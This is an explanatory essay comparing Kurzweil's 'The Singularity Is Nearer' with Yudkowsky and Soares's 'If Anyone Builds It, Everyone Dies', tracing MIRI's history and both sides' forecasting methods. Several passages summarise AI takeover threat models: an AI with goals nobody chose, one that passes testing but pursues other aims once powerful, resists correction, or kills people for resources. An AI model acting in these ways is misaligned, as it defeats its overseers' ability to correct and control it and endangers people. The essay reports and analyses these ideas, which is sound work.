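# Kurzweil's "The Singularity Is Nearer" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" compared

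## What are the two books, and who wrote them?

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are books for general readers about what happens once artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects people to join their brains to AI and live longer, richer lives as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at a research institute in Berkeley, California, expect such AI to kill everyone and want a worldwide halt to its development. But all three think that machines can become far more intelligent than people, that this may happen soon, and that ordinary life would end if it did.

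### The authors

Kurzweil became known for his text-to-speech software, scanning machines and music synthesizers, and he holds the US National Medal of Technology. He has been involved with AI since 1964, when as a high-school student he met two of its pioneers, Marvin Minsky and Frank Rosenblatt. He later studied under Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also works in the industry he writes about. Google hired him in 2012 as a director of engineering, and by 2024 his title was Principal Researcher and AI Visionary.

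Yudkowsky left high school and the Orthodox Judaism of his Chicago childhood to work on AI, as David Kushner (2023) recounts in the *Rolling Stone* article *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids*. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but he changed his mind within a few years. He has influenced many people who disagree with him. He now wants to stop the work of OpenAI and other companies, but OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

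Soares, born in 1989, is a computer scientist who briefly overlapped with Kurzweil at Google before leaving in 2014 to join MIRI. He ran the institute from 2015 and became its president in 2023, when MIRI shifted from technical research towards warning policymakers and the public.

### The two books

Viking published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in the United States on 25 June 2024, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain. The American edition has 432 pages and cost $35, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. The book is the sequel to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he wrote that humanity was in the early stages of a transition beyond the limits of biology. He now thinks the transition is nearing its end. He tells readers who found the subject remote in 2005 that a baby born today will be finishing college when the singularity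 arrives.

"The Singularity Is Nearer" has eight chapters. Kurzweil opens with a history of the universe in six stages, in which humanity is about to pass from the fourth (brains that build technology) to the fifth (brains merged with it). The second chapter covers how AI developed and what it still lacks, and the third covers consciousness and personal identity. The fourth, "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", is the longest at 84 pages, and the next two are about jobs and health. Kurzweil discusses the dangers in chapter 7, "Peril", which is 20 pages long. He closes with a short dialogue with Cassandra, named after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed.

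Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September 2025, and the British edition came out two days later. The British publisher was The Bodley Head (University of Lancashire, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), which also published Kurzweil's book there. At 272 pages, Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the shorter of the two. Its American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* and its British one is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. MIRI wrote in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) that the book was intended for "not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone". Yudkowsky defended the bluntness in an interview with Reed Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. He said that people have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist, and that at some point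 someone has to say what is happening and see how the world responds.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has three parts, which Lincoln Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, describes as the logical case, a story of how a takeover might happen, and a discussion of what to do. In the introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish facts about the future that are easy to predict from those that are hard. For example, nobody can predict the moves that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will make against a human player, but anyone can predict who will win. They consider the outcome of superintelligence an easy call and the date of its arrival a hard one.

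In the first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what intelligence is, how companies produce modern AI, why such an AI might pursue goals that nobody chose for it, and why people would lose a conflict with it. The second part is a three-chapter story about a fictional AI called Sable. In the third part, they compare the safety problem with the engineering of space probes and nuclear reactors, and argue for an international halt. MIRI also maintains an online supplement with answers to objections for each chapter and a draft treaty.

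Each book's title reflects its thesis. Kurzweil's subtitle is *When We Merge with AI*, and he treats the merger as something that will happen. As computing gets cheaper, biology becomes better understood and engineering reaches smaller scales, he expects tiny machines to link the human brain to extra layers of artificial neurons on remote computers. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their title with "if", which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes as a deliberate choice, since they think the outcome is still avoidable.

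Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This does not rule out a safe superintelligence built later by people who know more. Soares put the claim a little less absolutely when he told the writer Yascha Mounk that everybody dying is "the most likely outcome".

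### What the main terms mean

In mathematics, a *singularity* is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero, and in physics it is the center of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Kurzweil borrows the word as a metaphor and says explicitly that he does not expect the rate of change to become infinite. He means a change too radical for present human minds to comprehend, which he identifies with the merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he writes that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold", while a remark of his that appears in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) puts the increase at a billionfold.

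The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had used the word differently in 1993, to mean the moment when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. If superhuman AI arrived in 2030 and nobody ever connected a brain to it, that would be a singularity in Vinge's sense but not in Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky grew up reading Vinge, and the circle around his institute used the word in roughly Vinge's sense.

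*Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do any cognitive task a capable person can do. Kurzweil expects it by 2029 and measures it by the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil adds that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instantly answering every mathematical problem would give it away. In his view, by the time an AI reaches human level in everything, it will be far above the best humans in most fields.

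Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably avoid the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means. Keep the Future Human's essay on grades of AI, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, describes the level that modern writers often call AGI as one that no single human reaches, closer to that of a large group of top experts combined.

*Superintelligence*, the next step up, is defined by Yudkowsky and Soares as AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task", according to Jakub Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal publication Lawfare. These tasks include science, invention, strategy and improving itself. AI companies don't have to reach that level by human effort alone. An *intelligence explosion*, nicknamed "foom", would occur if AI systems became good enough at AI research to build better systems, which would then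 build even better ones. Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson debated the idea at book length in 2008.

Kurzweil also describes a feedback loop, which he calls the *law of accelerating returns*. He argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps engineers design the next. His loop involves a whole civilization, including its people, and spans more than a century, whereas an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few data centers.

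*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky earlier called this goal "Friendly AI". He and Soares trace the phrase "AI alignment problem" to "Corrigibility", a 2014 paper they wrote with two colleagues. Alignment requires more than obedience, because a system could do everything its makers asked during testing and still have goals that lead it elsewhere once it has more power. This possibility is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

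### How a large language model learns

Both books discuss *large language models*, the kind of AI system that includes OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. These differ from older systems based on written rules, which Kurzweil describes in some detail. In the 1970s researchers built one such system, MYCIN, to diagnose infections. For example, if a patient had fungal meningitis and certain test results were negative, MYCIN treated one particular organism as unlikely. Expert evaluators in 1979 found that it did at least as well as the doctors they compared it with. Anyone could read the rules, but they were hard to extend because correcting one mistake tended to cause others. With *n* rules there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 combinations that might go wrong, so twenty rules allow more than a million.

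Engineers train a language model rather than writing rules of this kind for it. They set up a mathematical structure containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. They then feed it text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text "the capital of France is", the untrained model spreads probability over every token it has, so "Paris" gets almost none. A procedure called gradient descent works out which way a small change to each weight would make "Paris" more probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After months of this, over trillions of words, the model predicts text very well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

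In a second stage, developers make the model useful by training it further on examples of correctly followed instructions and on people's ratings of its answers, as Louis Bouchard explains in *How LLMs Learn*. Recent improvements in ability come increasingly from this later training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment.

The result is a list of numbers that works, but that nobody can read the way they would read a program. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown, not crafted", and compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behavior. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a set of mathematics lessons that takes no position on extinction, also teaches that researchers design the framework but the behavior emerges from the tuning, which makes it very hard to say why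 a model predicts what it does.

Both books recount how hand-written rules failed and training succeeded. Kurzweil presents this as the breakthrough that put human-level AI within reach. Yudkowsky and Soares also see it as the point when the field stopped trying to understand intelligence and settled for producing it.

### Where they agree and where they part

Kurzweil acknowledges the danger. He writes in his introduction that "our very survival is in question" if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical and political challenges of the coming decades. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Kurzweil, believe machines can surpass human intelligence. They argue that nothing in physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, that companies have strong commercial reasons to build superintelligence, and that AI that automates AI research could help them do so quickly. Kurzweil gives several dates for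 his predictions, but Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when superintelligence will arrive.

Kurzweil disagrees most deeply with Yudkowsky and Soares about what a superintelligence would be in relation to people. Kurzweil told Kushner, "It's not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars", and in his book he calls AI an extension of ourselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect "an alien mechanical mind" with purposes of its own and little use for humans. These views lead them to different advice. Kurzweil wants people to manage the risks while development continues, and thinks there are promising ways to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no known method would work on a superintelligence, and that humanity should therefore not build one.

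### The pairing of 2023

Kushner compared Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in September 2023, nine months before Kurzweil's book appeared and two years before Yudkowsky and Soares's. He presented Kurzweil as the personification of AI's promise and Yudkowsky as the personification of its peril. Kurzweil, then 75 and taking 150 supplements a day, described a chatbot he had built from his late father's letters and essays so that he could talk with his father again. Yudkowsky described microscopic machines that could spread through the air, hide in the human bloodstream and kill everyone in the same second. Kushner found that both men thought people should assert themselves while AI is still young.

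Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029, and he expects humans to merge with AI in 2045. Kushner's article incorrectly says he expects computers to surpass human intelligence by 2045.

Kushner also reports that Yudkowsky once believed in Kurzweil's kind of future. The old label for such people was *singularitarian*, meaning someone who expects a singularity and thinks people should act to make it go well. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote "The Singularitarian Principles", which described the singularity as possible, beneficial and something to work towards. He still believes it is possible. In 2005 Kurzweil applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. Kurzweil is a singularitarian by either definition.

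## How did Kurzweil and Yudkowsky come to part ways?

Yudkowsky got his idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge rather than from Kurzweil. As a teenager, he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. In a 1998 message titled *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he remembered thinking first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

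In November 1996, at 17, Yudkowsky put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. In *Sites*, the message announcing it, Yudkowsky (1996) described minds smarter than human as utterly incomprehensible and thought it futile to discuss life after the singularity. He still wanted to get there "as fast as possible". Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the source of his 2029 forecast, did not appear until 1999.

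### Yudkowsky's plan to hurry

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained how he meant to bring about the singularity. Programmers would write a "seed AI" that was less intelligent than a person at first but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He hoped that an industry built around AI tools for programmers would bring the project volunteers and improvements. He planned to raise money from foundation grants and donations, and in the long run probably mostly from Silicon Valley millionaires. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005.

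These dates were deadlines rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, meaning engineering at the scale of molecules, was the most likely cause of human extinction, and that a superhuman AI had to exist before anyone fought a war with nanotechnology. The safest path he saw required rich supporters in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". He thought his supporters should resist any attempt by governments to regulate AI, and evade the rules if they passed. He also considered moving the project to Australia or China.

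The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. MIRI (2024), in its *Mission and Strategy Update*, names Yudkowsky and the couple who funded it, Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the founders. Kurzweil was not a founder, and his documented work with the institute began six years later, although Kushner writes that Yudkowsky launched it to speed up AI "along with Kurzweil and the Immortals". Kushner also calls the young Yudkowsky a "Kurzweilian true believer", although Yudkowsky's early writings owe much more to Vinge.

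The founders were in a hurry because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. At the time, Yudkowsky reasoned roughly that if some things really are right, a superintelligence will be clever enough to discover them and will act accordingly. If nothing is right, he thought, a world in which AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one. Either way, one may as well build a superintelligence quickly. He accepted the consequences, writing in a passage that Kushner quotes, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

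The mistake is in the words "and will act accordingly". A machine could learn exactly what people consider right, and predict their moral judgments better than they can, without being motivated to act on them. Some philosophers think that nobody can truly judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it, a view called moral internalism. Yudkowsky's early plan risked everyone's life on a strong version of that view, which he now thinks is false.

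### How the belief collapsed

Yudkowsky gave it up in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated an AI's goals as something its makers have to design. A "Friendly AI" had to stay friendly even after improving far beyond the human level. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being stupid or believing something false, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

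Yudkowsky was still fairly confident. He considered the objection that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might turn the solar system into computers and exterminate humanity in the process. He replied that everyone who hears this story knows the AI has done something unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgment might need no compromises in its design. This reply has a gap much like the one in his earlier argument, because an AI can understand a judgment without sharing it. He also still opposed government restraint. In his comparison of policies, he put a minus sign next to both regulation and relinquishment, which means giving up a technology altogether.

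Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the device he invented for it, which makes a chosen outcome happen through a physical effect, without any thought. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a device that guarantees C must first bring about A and then B. Yudkowsky had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and he now saw that both, like the device, are *optimization processes*, meaning that they squeeze the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes.

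An AI of this kind needs a model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and a *utility function*, U, which gives every outcome a score. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected score, Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given that action and the sum runs over all outcomes. More intelligence gives the AI better estimates of P but no reason to change U. An AI that gives a high score to paperclips and none to people will get better at making paperclips as it gets smarter.

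Yudkowsky then looked back at an AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind works like this, and that his own did not. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not utility maximizers. If even one possible superintelligence would be indifferent to people, then intelligence does not guarantee morality, and Yudkowsky's old argument still fails. But the idea of an optimization process does not show whether the AI systems that companies build will resemble a utility maximizer.

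In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates the realization to late 2002. MIRI puts its change of focus around 2003, and LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* also places the last step in 2003. Yudkowsky wrote his account in 2008 and says he is unsure of the order of events, but the documents from 1999 and 2001 confirm where he started.

Yudkowsky also took a practical lesson from the episode. He had known that people could die out, but he had never felt that the good future could fail to happen. Now he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments and intentions were. He concluded that someone who does not know how to build a safe AI should stop and say so. He found this hard, because AI researchers gain status by being ready to write code.

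Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the discussion below the essay that this was risky too. He thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and would probably finish after somebody else had built the first powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the result will be good. The leading AI companies have acted more in line with Legg's view.

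### Kurzweil's steadier course

Kurzweil's views changed much less. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, assuming that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read part of the book before publication and was alarmed. In 2000 he wrote an essay for *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", urging people to give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

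Kurzweil took Joy's fears seriously and devoted a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to the dangers. But he rejected a broad ban, arguing that it would require a totalitarian government, deprive people of great benefits, and drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not develop defenses. He preferred narrow restrictions and more spending on protection, although he conceded that no purely technical strategy could reliably contain a greater intelligence. In the early 2000s Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both opposed relinquishment, and only Yudkowsky later changed his mind.

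### The Singularity Summits

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky began to share a stage in 2006, at the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford University on 13 May. The Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had founded the annual conference, and Kurzweil's website was one of the sponsors. According to the press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil would give the keynote and discuss whether the singularity would come gradually or suddenly, and how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky would discuss how to shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity.

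MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Kurzweil on the program every year from 2006 to 2012 and Yudkowsky in five of those seven years. In 2007 Yudkowsky was one of three people in a dialogue with Kurzweil. The conference regularly drew more than 800 people. The 2010 speakers included Legg and Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind that year.

Yudkowsky also gave a talk at the 2007 Summit explaining how he differed from Kurzweil. In the written version, he complained that people were mashing several ideas together into "Singularity paste", and he separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger version (Yudkowsky, 2007).

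| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after that | Vinge |
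| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design minds that are smarter still | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits intervene | I. J. Good and Yudkowsky |

Good was a British statistician who described the intelligence explosion in 1965. A simple calculation shows why "more than one" matters. Suppose each gain in intelligence allows an AI to find a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the gains shrink, and their total never exceeds twice the first gain. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth gain is over a hundred times the first. Yudkowsky thought *k* would stay above 1 for long enough to produce a superintelligence, but that depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms, which can't be determined from this calculation.

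The core claims of the three schools support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. When Kurzweil extended a curve of computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe 2099, he assumed that such an AI wouldn't speed up progress and that people could foresee what it would do. Yudkowsky also moved between schools. In 1996 he insisted that the future was incomprehensible, but by 2025 he and Soares considered the outcome of superintelligence easy to predict.

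### A nominal board member, and the sale of a name

Kurzweil was also, at least on paper, a member of the institute's board. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history published online soon after the institute changed its name, says he served in various capacities up to 2010. Its author took the dates 2007 to 2010 from Wikipedia and vaguely recalled seeing Kurzweil's name on a list of members. A commenter who had read the minutes replied that there had been a misunderstanding between Kurzweil and Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, and that Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of that time. Another commenter thought he had attended one meeting at most. The dates are therefore only formally correct, and there is no sign that he helped run the institute.

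Kurzweil put more effort into Singularity University, which he founded in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize competitions. It taught entrepreneurs and executives about new technologies and encouraged them to use these to help humanity. According to *The Singularity Wars*, Yudkowsky called this sort of thing "technoyay", and the two organizations shared almost nothing except the word "Singularity" in their names.

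They settled the confusion in December 2012, when Singularity University bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute, which agreed to change its name as part of the deal. The following month the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff had done market research, in which researchers warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a "partisan" name. The staff also wanted to concentrate on technical research, and had already handed their training in rational thinking to a separate organization. One supporter was delighted to see the Summit go, and said it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute.

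Kurzweil joined Google in the same month as the sale. His team worked on language. Kushner describes one of its projects, Talk to Books, which used more than 100,000 books to answer people's questions.

In 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten human survival, Kurzweil replied in *Time* with the essay "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence". He pointed out that humanity had lived with existential risks since the nuclear drills of his childhood. He also thought that films misled people by showing a few groups fighting over a single AI, when a billion or two people were already using AI on their phones. He recommended managing the danger on the model of the safety guidelines that biologists had drawn up at Asilomar, California, in 1975 for work with altered DNA.

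This is a better answer to the fear that a tyrant or a small group will control AI than to Yudkowsky's fear. If nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals, handing it to two billion people does not help. The Asilomar comparison has a similar weakness. The biologists could study their microbes in a sealed laboratory, but Yudkowsky had assumed since 2001 that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

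### Soares and the years of research

Soares joined MIRI in 2014, a year after the institute had turned to what it called agent foundations, which was mathematical research into how an ideal reasoner would behave. The problems included how such a reasoner could trust a smarter version of itself and why it would let people correct it. Soares was the first author of "Corrigibility," a paper on the second problem. In 2017, under his leadership, MIRI moved most of its effort to a new program that involved more engineering.

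In December 2020 Soares announced that the new program had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing down its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He recommended preparing for a miracle, by which he meant a development that would prove part of his thinking wrong.

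On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling the chance from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as doubling it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. This measure gave people a reason to do useful work even if they expected to fail. It also discouraged them from cheering themselves up with convenient assumptions, or from doing something wild because they had nothing left to lose. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers asked whether he was joking. He answered ambiguously, but his other writing from these months is just as bleak.

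A colleague noted in 2024 that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly called alignment extremely difficult, and might be less surprised by a breakthrough. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted researchers to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying brains into computers, and let the smarter people solve the problem. This is surprisingly close to Kurzweil's view, although they want the enhancement to happen before anybody builds a superintelligence.

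### MIRI turns to politics

For most of its history the institute had little faith in governments. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce. Even in 2016, Yudkowsky could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

MIRI gave three reasons for changing course in 2023. First, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some MIRI staff had expected, and made it more plausible that companies could reach dangerous AI with few new ideas. Second, the public reacted more sensibly than the staff had predicted. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky responded with an article in *Time* demanding an indefinite worldwide halt. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Third,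 prominent scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a loss of hope in solving alignment in time and a relative gain of hope in an agreement between governments. The institute still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us" but chose it because everything else seemed even less likely to work.

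Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the decision. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, thought that research was still the institute's main strength, and that well-grounded technical arguments would do more to persuade government advisers and AI companies than philosophical appeals to the public. A reader of the announcement thought that MIRI was giving up too early, because perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a good argument against treating twenty years of failure as proof that alignment is impossible. But if most MIRI researchers were right when they said in an autumn 2023 poll that human-level AI was less than ten years away, there was not much time left for a similar breakthrough.

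In May 2024, a month before *The Singularity Is Nearer* came out, MIRI (2024) stated in its *Communications Strategy* that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. It was considering "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and an online reference for the details that would not fit. These became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its supplement. MIRI also wanted to rely less on Yudkowsky as its public face, and Soares, by then its president, became his co-author. MIRI still maintained in the same document that it would be tragic if humanity never built superhuman AI.

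### How Yudkowsky's side explained the break

The science writer John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, assuming he was a disciple of Kurzweil, and it went badly. When Horgan interviewed him again in 2016, for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he asked how Yudkowsky's vision differed from Kurzweil's.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Kurzweil on many points. He did not think that trends in computing power could predict when AI would arrive, or that a merger of humans and machines was likely to produce the first superhuman minds. He doubted that strong AI would come from studying the brain, any more than the first airplanes had looked like birds. He also disagreed that everything was speeding up. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, and that productivity in rich countries was stagnating. Most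 importantly, he did not think that things would turn out well by default. He thought a good outcome was possible, but only through hard work that those in charge might have no immediate incentive to do.

Yudkowsky had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had come to stand for too many incompatible things. On his website he complains of its "unsavory connotations" and tells readers to forget it. Soares, however, has said that he still uses the word for the arrival of superintelligence.

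Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave his own explanation in an online discussion of whether the word was still useful. He had no objection to Kurzweil's hope for a rapid move from scarcity to abundance, and expected an even sharper transition himself. What he objected to was Kurzweil's reasoning. He thought Kurzweil treated broad trends such as economic growth almost mystically, and gave exact dates for inventions without any account of how he could know them. He also said that Kurzweil rejected five claims that Yudkowsky considers basic:

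- *Intelligence explosion*: AI that improves itself can become superintelligent very quickly.
- *Orthogonality*: a highly intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not make it kind.
- *Convergent instrumental goals*: systems with very different aims will want many of the same things, such as energy and raw materials.
- *Complexity of value*: nobody can reduce what people care about to a short formula.
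- *Fragility of value*: a future that gets most human values right but leaves one out could still be nearly worthless.

Kurzweil expects intelligent machines to design better ones, so "rejects" is too strong for the first of these. But he treats this as a continuation of the exponential growth already under way, with people taking part in it. Orthogonality by itself is not very controversial either. The economist Bryan Caplan, a skeptic about the danger, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" when Yudkowsky asked which of several such claims he denied (Caplan 2016).

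Bensinger's point about instrumental goals is better supported. When Kushner pressed Kurzweil in 2023 to name a risk, Kurzweil imagined an enemy who is more intelligent than you and "doesn't like you". Yudkowsky thinks an AI could kill people without disliking them. He told Horgan that the fatal scenario is an AI that "neither loves you nor hates you" and can use your atoms for something else.

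## How does each side forecast AI, and how have its forecasts done?

Kurzweil plots how much computing a dollar buys, estimates how much computing a human brain does, and works out when machines will match brains at a given price. He has published this method in enough detail for anyone to redo the arithmetic, so Bensinger's complaint that he gives exact dates without explaining how he could know them is only partly fair. Yudkowsky thinks this method cannot work for AI, and he and Soares offer no dates of their own.

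### The curve behind the dates

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil charts the best price-performance of any computer from 1939 to 2023, measured in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase, the points lie close to a straight line. The New Republic puts the gain at 20 quadrillion-fold over 80 years, or one doubling about every 18 months. Approximate figures for older machines extend the trend back to the 1880s. In a 2009 interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil stressed how smoothly the trend continued through wars and economic depression. Others have plotted much the same fall in cost, including the economist William Nordhaus, whose charts appear in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*.

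Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explained why he expects the trend to continue. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and they attract more money. Each method of building computers eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. He counted five such methods: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

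Kurzweil's mathematical model relates the computing power that a dollar buys, *V*, to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *W*. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Together these assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, and the solution is exponential growth, *W* = *W*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*kt*</sup>. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He calls this double exponential growth.

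The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that discoveries don't get harder. If doubling the available computing power raised the rate of discovery by only 41 percent (a factor of √2), knowledge would grow with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. The model therefore shows what would produce the trend, but most of the evidence that the trend will continue is still its past record.

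Kurzweil applies his law of accelerating returns not only to computers but also to DNA sequencing, the evolution of life and the history of technology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thinks the law proves the singularity inevitable. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) tested the law by imagining slightly different histories, such as one where a meteor delayed the evolution of life by many millions of years, or one where the ancient Greeks started a small industrial revolution. It concluded that the law is almost certainly wrong as an account of life and civilization, and is best read as a literary device. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* says Kurzweil seemed to have cherry-picked his charts, since plenty of technologies have not improved exponentially.

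Computing does much better on the test. Armstrong and his colleagues could think of few histories in which technological civilization survived the past fifty years without computers improving exponentially. Since Kurzweil bases his dates for AI mainly on computing, most of his forecast can stand even if his argument about evolution fails.

### How Kurzweil got 2029 and 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

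By 2005, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil preferred to estimate the brain's computing power from the amount needed to reproduce what one part of it does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that matching the image processing in part of the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons involved, so matching all of it would take roughly 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. Research on hearing gave a similar figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10<sup>15</sup>. Kurzweil used 10<sup>16</sup> to be on the safe side.

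Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He allowed roughly another decade for the software, which he thought researchers would develop by scanning the brain and working out how each region functions. This puts human-level AI at the end of the 2020s, in line with the 2029 date he had given in 1999.

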